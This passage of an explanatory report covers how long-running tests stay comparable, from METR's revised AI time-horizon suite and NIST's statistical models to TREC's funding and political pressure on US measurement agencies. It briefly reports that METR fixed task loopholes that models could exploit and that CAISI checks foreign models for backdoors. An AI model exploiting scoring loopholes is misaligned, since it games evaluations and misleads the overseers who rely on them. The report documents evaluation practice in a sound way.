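NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. A trend across different tests has to use generalized accuracy, because the original questions are gone.

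Suppose a model always gives the same answers to a 200-question test and gets 80 per cent right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80 per cent. Its generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the wider population of possible questions, has a standard error of nearly 3 points, because another 200 questions might have suited it better or worse. NIST's *New Report* notes that two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population.

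The report recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, a family of methods closely related to item response theory. Keller and colleagues applied them to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. The method gave narrower margins of error than simpler calculations but required more assumptions about the data. On GPQA-Diamond, a hard science test, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for AI models. A steward therefore can't make a new test as hard as the old one just by asking experts to match the questions, and has to try them on models too.

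### What METR's revisions changed

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do unaided, has a suite of mostly software tasks and measures each task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it. To track progress, it fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success. Because the difficulty measure comes from people, METR can add a task without first running old models on it.

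In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because of confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that models could exploit. It also switched to different testing software. METR (2026) then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
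| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Most of these changes fall within the wide margins of error, but the estimated horizons of old models went down and those of new models went up, so the trend since 2023 became steeper. The doubling time for horizons fell from 165 days to 131, which makes growth about a quarter faster, although no model had changed. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused the old estimates for the three earliest models.

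METR could partly separate the causes because it had run five models on the old tasks with both sets of software. Two of them did significantly better with the old software, but switching software raised some estimated horizons and lowered others. On the new tasks, the three models METR compared got nearly the same results with either set of software. METR therefore attributes most of the revision to the changed tasks and to chance, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

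The long tasks are the weakest part of the scale. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. As models reached these lengths, the results also became more sensitive to choices in the analysis. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in a statistical setting that restrains extreme estimates, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and earlier models' by less (METR, 2026). By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

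### Leaks, lost models and better testers

If carried-over questions leak, new systems do better on them, and analysts who use those questions to link the tests will mistake the gain for progress. The leak also makes the fresh questions look harder than they are. Analysts can catch a single leaked question because it becomes easier while the others don't, and they can drop it from the link. If the whole block leaks, the result looks the same as real improvement. Running an old model on the fresh questions would reveal the problem, since its ability can't have changed.

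Continuing a trend after the test changes requires an old model that can be retested. In principle, AI testers have an advantage over NAEP because a stored model does not change, while NAEP can never retest the nine-year-olds of 1971. But developers withdraw models. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer available and others would have needed major changes to the testing tools. Open-weight models are safer reference points because a steward can keep its own copy.

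Elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full ability, also improves. Suppose an old model scored 40 per cent with the tools of its day and a new one scores 65 with today's. If the old model scores 50 with today's tools, then 10 of the 25 points came from better testing. The scores Epoch AI measured on SWE-bench Verified rose in this way after it improved its tools. The split is approximate, because testers may have designed today's tools for newer models, and an old one may not be able to use them properly.

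A steward can reduce the confusion by testing each new model with both a fixed, old setup and the best current one. The fixed setup gives a fairer trend, but the higher score matters more for a safety decision because people who misuse the model will also have the better tools.

### What to archive

None of these repairs is possible unless the steward kept the right material.

| What to keep | Why |
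|---|---|
| Every version of the questions, answers and scoring program, with some questions still secret | To carry questions over and rerun old tests |
| Each system's result on each question, including repeated attempts | To estimate difficulty and find questions that have leaked or changed |
| Prompts, tools, software and limits on time and computing | To separate better models from better elicitation |
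| The exact models, or a right to use them | To run old systems on new tests |
| Human results, with the conditions and which times are only estimates | To check scales that depend on human performance |
| The analysis code and all corrections | To recalculate the whole trend after a mistake |

Continued access is the hardest thing to secure for closed models. A steward is in the best position to ask for it before the first test, while the developer still wants the result.

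## Who pays for a test over decades, and who keeps the knowledge?

A steward needs money every year for new questions, judges and storage, even when the technology is out of fashion. TREC, for example, cost about $29 million in 2009 prices from 1991 to 2009, or $1.5 million a year, according to *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010). NIST commissioned the study from RTI International, a non-profit research institute. One sentence in the study gives the cost as $41.7 million, but its yearly figures add up to $29 million, and Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) also give about $29 million.

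### Where the money goes

Assembling the data alone can take a lot of work. Donna Harman, who started TREC at NIST, wanted about a million documents of half a dozen types for the first collection. *TREC*, a blog post by one of the people who assembled the collection, describes truckloads of magnetic tape in incompatible formats, some of them nearly impossible to decipher. The team also had to obtain the legal right to distribute the documents. Rowe and colleagues found that preparing the documents for a collection could take hundreds of hours and, in some cases, cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

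Soboroff and Awad explain that most of NIST's assessors are retired intelligence analysts, whom NIST trains for each track. One 2025 track covered news in several languages, so it needed bilingual assessors and roughly three times as much judging. Tracks in which systems write answers are expensive because each new system writes new text that somebody has to judge from scratch. The steward therefore pays again for each system instead of once for the whole collection.

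Staff account for most of the expense of frontier tests. IFP, a think tank, estimated what CAISI would need to carry out its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It puts the cost of each technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including overheads. Its formula allocates roughly 85 per cent of the budget to staff and overheads, 8 per cent to contracts and grants, and 7 per cent to computing. Its summary has no separate line for secure hosting, which could be a large expense if CAISI had to guard developers' model weights.

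IFP also assumes that tests "can run for many years before needing major updates", which would let CAISI move staff from building tests to running them. Recent tests haven't lasted that long. FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated in 14 months, and OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified within two years. A steward of frontier tests should expect to keep paying for new ones.

### Did TREC repay its cost?

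A company that pays for a public test collection also helps its competitors, so every company has a reason to let someone else pay. Rowe and colleagues use this to argue for public funding. To find out whether the funding was worthwhile, they first considered counting the hours that TREC had saved. But researchers couldn't say what they would have done without TREC, and some interviews suggested that some companies might not have existed without it.

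The researchers therefore surveyed people who worked on search, using a method called a bidding game. It asked whether TREC had contributed at least a certain sum to the research of the respondent's organisation. If the respondent said yes, the survey asked again with a higher sum, and if no, with a lower one, until the answer changed. The sum was

(M + N × V × P) × X

M is the membership fee of the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes many TREC documents. The study put it at about $20,000 for academics and $200,000 for companies. N is the number of search researchers the respondent could speak for, and X is the number of years they had used TREC. V is the yearly cost of one researcher, about $146,000. P started at 50 per cent and changed with each answer. For a company with ten researchers and ten years of use, the first question would have been whether TREC had been worth at least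 $9.3 million.

The survey received 404 responses, and the study used the 93 from people who said they worked for American organisations. Rowe and colleagues then used research spending to estimate the benefits to organisations that had not answered. They discounted all amounts by 7 per cent a year, so later benefits counted for less.

| | Reported benefits only | With estimates for other organisations |
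|---|---|---|
| Benefits, 1991–2009 | $105 million | $153 million |
| Benefits after discounting | $53.3 million | $80.7 million |
| Costs after discounting | $15.9 million | $15.9 million |
| Benefit per dollar of cost | $3.35 | $5.07 |

NIST has quoted the two ratios in a presentation on TREC, but they are much less certain than their decimal places suggest. The researchers recruited respondents through the mailing lists of TREC and a society for search research, and they admit that the sample was somewhat biased towards people who had benefited. They also acknowledge that the first sum in a bidding game can influence the final answer. In this study, the first sum was half the organisation's spending on search researchers, plus the membership fee.

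A few companies may account for much of the total benefit. The 28 respondents who worked for companies, out of 93 in all, reported 86 per cent of the benefits. Their reported benefits jumped from $3.3 million in 1997 to $8.6 million in 1998, which suggests that one or two large firms had a big effect. The study also compares TREC with a world in which nobody built anything like it. If another organisation would have done so a few years later, TREC deserves credit only for the benefits of having it sooner.

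But the estimate leaves out everyone who uses search engines. Respondents' guesses implied that TREC had saved American web users up to 3.15 billion hours between 1999 and 2009, which Rowe and colleagues sensibly considered too subjective to price. They also found that Eric Brewer had based the Inktomi search engine on a formula that another Berkeley researcher published at TREC. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving search research but thought it had mattered less to web search since the early 2000s, because its collections had not kept up with the size of the web.

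TREC probably repaid its cost. Even if respondents overstated its value threefold, the reported benefits would still exceed the costs. The ratio of benefits to costs is much harder to know.

### Sponsors pay and choose

TREC's money came from several sources, and their shares kept changing. In the table, "other agencies" includes the National Security Agency and the Central Intelligence Agency, and "outside government" includes universities that built collections.

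| Thousands of 2009 dollars | NIST | DARPA | Other agencies | Outside government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 0 | 674 | 0 | 0 |
| 1996 | 1,221 | 786 | 0 | 121 |
| 2002 | 570 | 485 | 971 | 146 |
| 2006 | 422 | 0 | 1,275 | 90 |
| 2009 | 1,279 | 292 | 75 | 25 |
| All years, 1991–2009 | 11,189 | 5,868 | 10,104 | 1,886 |

The accounts are imperfect. They show no federal money at all for 1997, although 51 groups took part in TREC that year.

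Defence and intelligence agencies paid more than half of the total and also influenced what TREC tested. TREC states in its call for 2027 that the choice of tracks depends partly on "the interests of the participants and sponsors". A programme committee from government, industry and universities decides, which limits what any one sponsor can demand. But a track that needs expensive judging has a better chance if an agency wants the results.

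Sponsors had a similar influence on speech testing. According to NIST, its open speech recognition challenge, OpenASR, covered one part of MATERIAL, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder. This gives the steward a customer with a real problem, but also ties the test to a programme that will eventually end. DARPA funded TREC mainly through Tipster and paid nothing from 2003 to 2008.

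Steady funding from NIST helped TREC survive these changes. Between 2008 and 2009, the other agencies' contribution fell from $850,000 to $75,000. NIST raised its own by $360,000 and DARPA returned, so total spending fell by only 16 per cent. A steward that relied entirely on sponsors would have had to find new ones or cancel tracks. But a steward with a guaranteed budget might keep running tests that nobody needs, so some dependence on outside sponsors is probably healthy.

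### Volunteers, archives and memory

Much of TREC's work doesn't appear in NIST's budget. Track coordinators are volunteers, and their employers usually pay for their time. In TREC's call for 2026, the seven tracks have 40 coordinator positions, and only one of the people listed gives NIST as an employer. Several work for companies that sell search or AI products. Their help saves public money, but it also gives those companies a say in how TREC designs its tests.

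The volunteers depend on NIST too. Upadhyay and colleagues, who organise the RAG track from universities and companies, say they use NIST's "institutional knowledge and resources". Someone at NIST has to know how to train assessors, or why an earlier attempt to save on judging produced a biased collection. A coordinator who joins for two or three years can't easily learn this alone.

Published records preserve some of that knowledge. NIST keeps an online archive of each year's proceedings, data, participants and submitted runs, which allowed researchers to rescore runs from 1999 more than 20 years later. NIST also distributes trec_eval, a free scoring program that reports about 85 measures for a run, so newcomers can calculate scores the same way earlier teams did.

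The Linguistic Data Consortium, at the University of Pennsylvania, does a similar job for documents and recordings. It assembled and published TREC's first large collection, and it still distributes the transcripts of the 2000 telephone test. Because it is separate from NIST, people can still get old material after NIST ends a series. But an archive preserves only what people wrote down, and they often don't record the reasons for a decision. A short note on each major choice, including the options the steward rejected, would take little effort and could save a successor from repeating an expensive mistake.

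### The cuts and shutdown of 2025

NIST lost many experienced people in 2025. In February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the agency was preparing to cut 497 people. In March, NIST dismissed 73 probationary staff, none of them technical, according to Axios (2025). Zhang (2026), in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*, used federal personnel data to show that more than 700 people left NIST during the year and its staff shrank by 17 per cent. The data showed no formal layoffs of permanent staff at NIST, but a hiring freeze made it hard to replace those who left.

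The Information Technology Laboratory, which runs TREC, lost about 89 people and had 289 left, a fall of nearly a quarter. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reports that the laboratory's director planned to focus resources on critical new technologies and the administration's priorities. The figures don't show how many of those who left had worked on TREC.

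The effect of the government shutdown is easier to see. The shutdown lasted 43 days and ended on 12 November 2025, according to AERA's *Federal Government Shutdown Ends, Funding and Data Activities Resume* (2025). NIST had planned to host TREC's November meeting on its campus, but TREC met online on 11 and 12 December instead. A NIST cryptography workshop was postponed to 2026, and Regenscheid (2025) warned participants in *MPTS Workshop and Preview Writeups* that its organisers couldn't answer emails during the shutdown.

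Soboroff and Awad refer to "an uncertain and challenging calendar" and report that one new track had to wait until 2026. In the track on specialist language models, GPT-5 did the judging that NIST's assessors were supposed to do. The shutdown may also be part of the reason for that change, but Kanoulas and colleagues don't explain it.

Participation still grew, from 46 groups in 2023 to 68 in 2024 and 73 in 2025. For 2026, TREC planned to run seven tracks, three fewer than in 2025, and to meet in person again. It also absorbed two sister series, one on video and one on language processing.

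### CASP and the risk of a single grant

CASP, a contest to predict the three-dimensional structures of proteins, has run since 1994. Laboratories give the organisers details of proteins whose structures they have not yet published, and teams submit predictions before the structures are released. CASP therefore gets the experimental results, its most expensive material, from work that others have paid for.

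CASP still needs staff to collect and assess the predictions. The NIH grant record *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* shows an award of $638,990 to the University of California, Davis, for the 2024 financial year. The grant had supported the centre since 2012, and its project period ended on 31 May 2025, which left a gap in CASP's funding.

Bigler-Coyne, writing for the NIH institute that funded CASP, credits it with inspiring similar contests on how proteins interact and what they do, but that reputation didn't guarantee CASP's next grant. When one of TREC's sponsors left, TREC still had staff on NIST's payroll and could ask other agencies for funding. A contest that relies on one grant can lose its staff between awards, even if the funder later decides to continue its support.

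### What frontier testers have to spend

CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 financial year. Congress provided up to $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The UK institute therefore probably has more to spend per employee, which would help it pay for computing and outside experts.

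Transformer also points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on several 2026 models list multiple weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Money may partly explain the difference, but access to the models and freedom to publish matter too.

| Budget or proposal | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| CAISI in 2026 | About $15 million |
| Ceiling for CAISI set by a House committee | $20 million |
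| IFP's estimate for basic tests and standards | $26 million |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for all of CAISI's tasks | $84 million |
| UK institute, from Transformer's comparison | Almost $90 million |
| Draft House bill | $100 million |

The draft bill would only authorise the $100 million, so Congress would still have to provide the money separately. House members tried to put a larger sum into a narrower bill that would establish CAISI in law, but a procedural rule limited them to $20 million, less than the president requested.

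IFP also suggests moving money within NIST, whose laboratories receive about $1.1 billion a year. Managers have considerable freedom in how they spend roughly 70 per cent of it. This could be quick, but some of the money might come from the Information Technology Laboratory, which has already lost staff and still has to run TREC. Other agencies could buy tests from CAISI, much as the intelligence agencies paid for TREC, but IFP considers this too piecemeal to support even a small centre.

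### When developers pay

Another proposal, the EPIC Act, would create a non-profit NIST Foundation that could accept money from companies and philanthropies. IFP wants the foundation to support fellowships and partnerships with industry, while Congress continues to pay for CAISI's core work. Private money could reach CAISI faster than an appropriation and would be easier to use for short projects.

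But the donors could include the companies whose models CAISI tests. Staff might hesitate to publish a damaging finding about a company that could stop funding their colleagues' fellowships the following year, even if it never asked for a favourable result. The FrontierMath arrangement went further, because OpenAI owned the problems it had paid for and could see most of the answers.

Companies have long paid the Linguistic Data Consortium for data, which carries much less of this risk because NIST does the scoring. A foundation could similarly limit donors' influence by pooling donations, publishing every donor's name and amount, and giving donors no say over tests or staff. A compulsory fee on all large developers would be safer, because a company couldn't withdraw its money after a bad result. Congress would have to create the fee, and the companies would probably lobby over its size.

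## What has protected measurement bodies from political pressure?

A well-funded steward can still lose its independence if a minister dislikes a result. NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, came close to this in 1953, when the Commerce Secretary removed its director after a dispute over a car battery additive. *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history, gives a detailed account that includes several of the Bureau's own mistakes.

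### The battery additive affair

Testing products for regulators cost the Bureau about $25,000 in 1952, a twentieth of 1 per cent of its budget. The Bureau had tested battery additives since 1919 and had never found one that helped. In 1948 Jess Ritchie, a self-taught engineer from Oakland, California, began pressing the Bureau to make an exception for AD-X2, a powder that he said could revive worn-out batteries. The Bureau's chemists found that AD-X2 was essentially a mixture of sodium sulphate and magnesium sulphate, two common salts.

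Many customers were convinced that the powder worked. But the instructions also told them to charge the battery slowly, in several cycles, which can revive a battery with or without an additive. These customers hadn't compared treated batteries with untreated ones, so they couldn't tell whether the powder had contributed anything.

The Bureau handled the early stages badly. George Vinal, its battery chief, tested AD-X2 on his own initiative in January 1949, but five months later he was still not admitting this in his letters. The Bureau had a policy of never naming commercial products, yet in 1950 it let the National Better Business Bureau, a business group that campaigned against misleading advertising, name AD-X2 in a bulletin. The group distributed 50,000 copies. Ritchie then mobilised his distributors, and 28 senators wrote to the Bureau in the second half of 1951.

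Allen Astin took over as acting director that autumn and tried to settle the matter with an open trial in 1952:

1. Ritchie proposed a test procedure and negotiated changes with the Bureau's staff.
2. The Bureau numbered the batteries and put AD-X2 into half of them, chosen at random.
3. Only Astin knew which ones contained it, so the scientists taking the measurements could not favour either group.
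4. Afterwards, a panel that included Ritchie's own people inspected plates from five treated and five untreated batteries.

The panel couldn't tell the treated plates from the untreated ones, and the measurements showed no benefit. Astin had written to Ritchie before the trial that he would expect Ritchie to accept such a result. But they had settled the question of when to replace acid with water only in conversation. Ritchie denied agreeing to it and rejected the trial.

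That December, staff of the Senate's small business committee released results of tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The committee's consultant, who had worked for Ritchie, said the results gave "complete support" to the manufacturer's claims. The press release left out an MIT scientist's comment that he could not connect the effects with any benefit in normal use. The Bureau tried to reproduce eight of MIT's findings and confirmed only one, that AD-X2 made smaller bubbles in very weak acid.

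### The removal of Allen Astin

After the Eisenhower administration took office in January 1953, Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks, a former president of the National Association of Manufacturers, asked an assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, to investigate. On 24 February the Post Office, relying on the Bureau's tests, began marking Ritchie's mail "Fraudulent" and returning it to senders. The postmaster general suspended the order after three days at Weeks's request. In early March Sheaffer banned the Bureau from giving out information on battery additives, and on 24 March he told Astin that Weeks wanted his resignation.

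The Bureau's director served at the president's pleasure, so the law did not protect Astin, although no previous administration had asked a director to leave. A week later, Weeks told the Senate committee that he was "not a man of science" but thought the Bureau was not objective enough, because its staff "discount entirely the play of the market place".

Newspapers and scientific societies took this to mean that the Bureau should produce politically acceptable results. As many as 400 Bureau staff threatened to resign, and the head of its weapons divisions warned that losing people from those divisions could set back the country's guided missile programme. On 1 May Astin defended the Bureau's work in a speech to some 500 physicists, according to the American Physical Society (APS, 2024).

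By then Weeks had let Astin stay on temporarily. He wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the battery tests, but its president, Detlev Bronk, refused to arrange this unless Astin stayed in the meantime. Weeks agreed on 17 April, the day before Astin was due to leave. The Bureau's Visiting Committee, a group of outside scientists who reviewed its work every year, unanimously urged Weeks to reinstate Astin permanently, and he did so in August. Sheaffer lost his authority over the Bureau and resigned in September.

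The Academy's committee reported on 30 October. It called the Bureau's battery testing excellent, concluded that the evidence supported the Bureau's view of AD-X2, and advised against further tests of the product.

### What saved the finding, and what did not

The Academy could confirm the finding because the Bureau had used untreated batteries for comparison and kept its records. During Sheaffer's ban, a Commerce official told the Bureau to burn its main report on additives, but they eventually agreed to lock the copies away instead. The head of the Bureau's photographic laboratory copied the underlying data in case anything happened to the original.

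Good records had not persuaded Weeks, though. Bronk had more influence because Weeks had publicly promised an outside review and needed the Academy's cooperation. The Bureau's staff also had some leverage, since industry would hire them and the armed forces needed them. Inside the department, Astin had an ally in James Worthy, an assistant secretary who had opposed the dismissal. NIST's history does not establish which of these mattered most, but Bronk's refusal came immediately before the reprieve.

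In *Physics Today*, the historian Joseph Martin describes how scientists fought Astin's removal and won. They also won the scientific verdict, but little else. The Post Office cancelled its fraud order in August 1953, before the Academy reported. The Federal Trade Commission dismissed its complaint in 1956, after a hearing examiner decided that the customers' testimony counterbalanced the scientific evidence. As far as NIST's historian could determine, nobody ever lifted the ban on the Bureau's battery publications, and the Bureau eventually stopped testing commercial products.

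### The labour statistics dismissal of August 2025

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes a monthly estimate of American employment, then revises it because many employers reply late. On 1 August 2025 it reported weak job growth in July and very large downward revisions to earlier months. President Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and called the figures "RIGGED".

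Trump accused McEntarfer of inflating job numbers before the 2024 election to help the Democrats, citing a downward revision of 818,000 jobs. But the BLS announced that revision under McEntarfer in August 2024, more than two months before the vote, which an agency trying to help the Democrats would have been unlikely to do. Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Value of Reliable Statistics* that the administration has never presented evidence of manipulation or incompetence at the BLS.

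They also estimated the economic damage. An index of economic policy uncertainty, based on the number of newspaper articles that discuss it, was sharply higher in the weeks after the firing than in the weeks before. Using earlier research on how uncertainty affects the economy, they put the loss at about $20 billion in output. By comparison, the BLS's annual budget was $704 million.

That figure is very rough. The weak jobs report and new US tariffs came in the same days, and both could have raised uncertainty. The firing also prompted many articles, so the index would probably have risen even if investors had trusted the data as much as before. Groshen is a former BLS commissioner, and the researchers thank McEntarfer for comments. But their explanation of why a firing could do harm is convincing even without the estimate. People who trusted the existing figures now had reason to wonder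 whether they could trust the next commissioner.

The BLS waited a year for its next confirmed commissioner, Brett Matsumoto, a career economist who had joined the bureau in 2015 and was working at the White House when Trump chose him. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that the Senate confirmed him 51 to 47 in August 2026, in a single vote on dozens of nominees. His appointment may reassure people who feared a partisan, but it won't replace the staff the bureau has lost. In *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* (Heckman, 2026), experts said that replacing the lost expertise would take time.

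Like Astin, McEntarfer had many defenders, but none of hers could withhold anything the president needed. Weeks had promised a review before making Astin's dismissal permanent, whereas Trump fired McEntarfer within hours and did not ask for one.

### The education statistics cuts

NCES, which runs the NAEP tests of schoolchildren, shrank from 104 staff in January 2025 to 12 a year later, according to *Institute of Education Sciences*, a December 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The Department of Education also ended 108 contracts across the research institute that includes NCES, without consulting the institute's acting director.

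The department had decided that the institute needed only 20 of its 192 people to meet its legal duties. Six months after the layoffs, the institute found that it lacked certain skills and began hiring again. At least seven of the first nine people it hired were staff it had laid off. GAO concluded that the department had not understood what staff the institute needed, and found that it still had no workforce plan.

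Grim, Snyder and Arora (2026), in *No One to Hand It To*, asked former NCES employees what the agency lost when they left. When asked which programmes were at risk, the largest group said all of them. Respondents worried about the quality of the surveys that continue as well as the loss of those that ended. People who have lost their jobs may overstate how badly their employer needs them, and several staff at the organisation that ran the survey were former NCES employees who also took part in it. Even so, GAO's evidence of rehiring supports the respondents' main point.

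NAEP itself suffered less. The department cancelled the 2025 long-term trend test for 17-year-olds, leaving a gap in that series, but NCES published the results for 9- and 13-year-olds in June 2026. According to Carrillo, those pupils took the test between October 2024 and March 2025, so nearly all the fieldwork was over by the time of the layoffs. Publication therefore shows that the remaining staff and contractors could finish a round, but not that they could design and run a new one.

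### How the formal protections performed

**Fixed terms** should let the head of an agency stay on when the presidency changes hands, and make an early removal conspicuous. They made the removals of McEntarfer at BLS and Peggy Carr at NCES easy to notice but did not prevent them. The BLS commissioner has a four-year term, but the law adds "unless sooner removed", and McEntarfer had served about a year and a half. The head of NCES has a six-year term, but in February 2025 the administration put Carr on leave more than two years before hers ended.

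**Staggered terms prevent a new government from replacing a whole board at once.** The National Assessment Governing Board, which sets policy for NAEP and decides which subjects to test and when, has staggered terms. Its members include politicians from both parties, teachers and testing specialists. This arrangement protected NAEP only partly. In 2025 the board dropped a number of planned tests to save money, but kept the main reading and mathematics tests. It has no control over NCES's staff, who run the tests, and it couldn't stop the department from dismissing them.

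**Release dates set long in advance** prevent a government from quietly holding back bad news until after an election. The White House's budget office, OMB, has rules for this, which the Data Foundation's *Statistical Policy Directives* lists as Directive No. 3 for major economic indicators and Directive No. 4 for other statistics. The BLS published its July 2025 figures on schedule, so the public had them before Trump reacted. A lapse in funding can still disrupt the schedule. During that autumn's government shutdown, the BLS could not carry out its October household survey and never published an unemployment rate for that month. The Bureau of Standards had no release dates for its battery reports in 1953, which made it easier for Sheaffer to suppress them.

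**Release by statisticians.** Under the same directives, the agency's staff prepare and issue the figures, and political officials must wait before commenting. The agency also followed these rules for the July 2025 report. In June 2026 the acting head of NCES, Matthew Soldner, presented the NAEP results. But GAO found that the institute's acting director was also acting as commissioner of NCES, so one person held both of the posts meant to keep statistics somewhat separate from the rest of the institute.

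OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 1 (2014) requires statistical agencies to produce relevant and timely figures, to be accurate, to be objective, and to protect the confidentiality of people who supply information. OMB also asked the departments to support the directive in a memo, *Department Support for Implementation of Statistical Policy Directive No. 1* (Shelanski 2014). Congress later wrote the duties into a law, which Trump signed in 2019 (Data Foundation, *The Public Trust Rule Turns One*). A 2024 OMB regulation, *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units*, gives more detailed instructions.

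These rules give statisticians grounds to refuse an order to alter a figure, but they did not stop the president from firing a commissioner or a department from dismissing nearly nine-tenths of an agency's staff. The law requires departments to support their statistical agencies, but that requirement had little effect at NCES.

**Outside review.** A respected outsider can check a disputed result and give a government a way to back down. The Academy did both in 1953. Nobody did such a review before McEntarfer's dismissal. GAO's review of the education cuts was thorough, but it came more than 20 months after the cuts began, and GAO can only make recommendations. Reviews are most useful before a decision becomes hard to reverse.

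### Setting priorities and changing findings

Elected governments are entitled to decide what to measure with public money. Education officials said the cuts were part of an effort to reimagine their institute's work, and that resources should go to students, parents and teachers. A government could reasonably decide that the country needs fewer education surveys, but it should change the law before dropping any that the law requires.

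Weeks also had a fair complaint about the Bureau of Standards' influence. Although the Bureau was not a regulator, the Post Office and the Federal Trade Commission could use its finding that a product was worthless to ruin the manufacturer. Neither the voters nor the manufacturer had much say in this. Vinal's failure to disclose his test suggests that the Bureau needed more outside scrutiny.

Independent experts make technical mistakes too, as NAEP's staff did with the 1986 reading test. A government also needs some way to remove a director who is incompetent or hides errors. It could still give directors some protection by asking an outside panel to examine the charge before removing them.

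A committee that reviewed the Bureau for Weeks in 1953 proposed dividing responsibility for commercial product tests between the Secretary and the director to keep the Bureau's scientists out of politics. The Secretary could decide whether battery additives were worth testing, but the scientists would decide what the tests showed.

To tell whether a government is setting priorities or interfering, it helps to ask whether it would have made the same decision if the result had been different.

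| Decision | Would a different result have changed it? |
|---|---|
| Moving the Bureau's weapons divisions to the armed forces, 1953 | Probably not, since reviewers thought weapons work had grown too large |
| Banning the Bureau's publications on battery additives, 1953 | Almost certainly, because officials doubted the finding |
| Firing the BLS commissioner, 2025 | Almost certainly, because Trump cited the figures as his reason |
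| Cutting the staff of NCES, 2025 | Probably not, since the cuts covered the whole institute |

The education cuts show the limits of this test, because a department can leave every published number alone and still make later numbers worse by dismissing the people who know how to produce them. It can also cancel an assessment before an unwelcome result appears and say it did so to save money. Without giving up control of the budget, governments should announce such cuts before the results are known, explain them, and let the agency say publicly which measurements will stop or become less reliable.

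### What NIST lacks

NIST is not one of the statistical agencies that OMB recognises. Its parent, the Commerce Department, has two, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The Commerce Secretary is therefore legally required to support the objectivity of those two agencies, but not of NIST's tests. NIST's director also has no fixed term. NIST publishes schedules and results for TREC and its face recognition tests by custom and by agreement with participants, and the directives on statistical releases don't stop a Commerce Secretary from delaying them.

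The companies and hospitals that give NIST software or data also lack the special legal confidentiality given to people who answer a statistical agency's surveys. They must rely on contracts and on general laws about trade secrets and government information. This matters most for sequestered tests, because a data provider that fears another part of the government will use its material may not take part.

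Recognition would help with publication and confidentiality, but the BLS and NCES both had it in 2025. NIST still has a Visiting Committee of outside experts, which can advise and object but cannot overrule the Secretary. CAISI, as part of NIST, therefore has little more formal protection than the battery chemists had in 1953.

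## What happened to the US government's AI testing centre between 2023 and 2026?

The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, a small office within NIST. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* traces it to an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023. In 2024 the institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST also lists a test that the institute and its British counterpart ran on a model before its release. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the institute stayed open.

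### Two institutes drop "safety" from their names

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, before the US renamed its own institute. Ministers said the British institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons. Its abbreviation, AISI, stayed the same, so people could still find its older work under that name.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy, its priorities changed so that it could be the AI industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's current page on NIST's website, still has the full list of tasks. They include testing for "demonstrable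 risks" in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. The centre is also meant to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign models, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

People disagreed about how much had changed. Axios had reported that the centre would probably shift from AI safety to speeding AI up. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Both were partly right, because the centre kept testing models for dangerous abilities but described its purpose differently. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) gave CAISI five focus areas, which include the adoption of American AI, its secure deployment and competition with China, but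 don't mention dangerous capabilities.

### A director for four days

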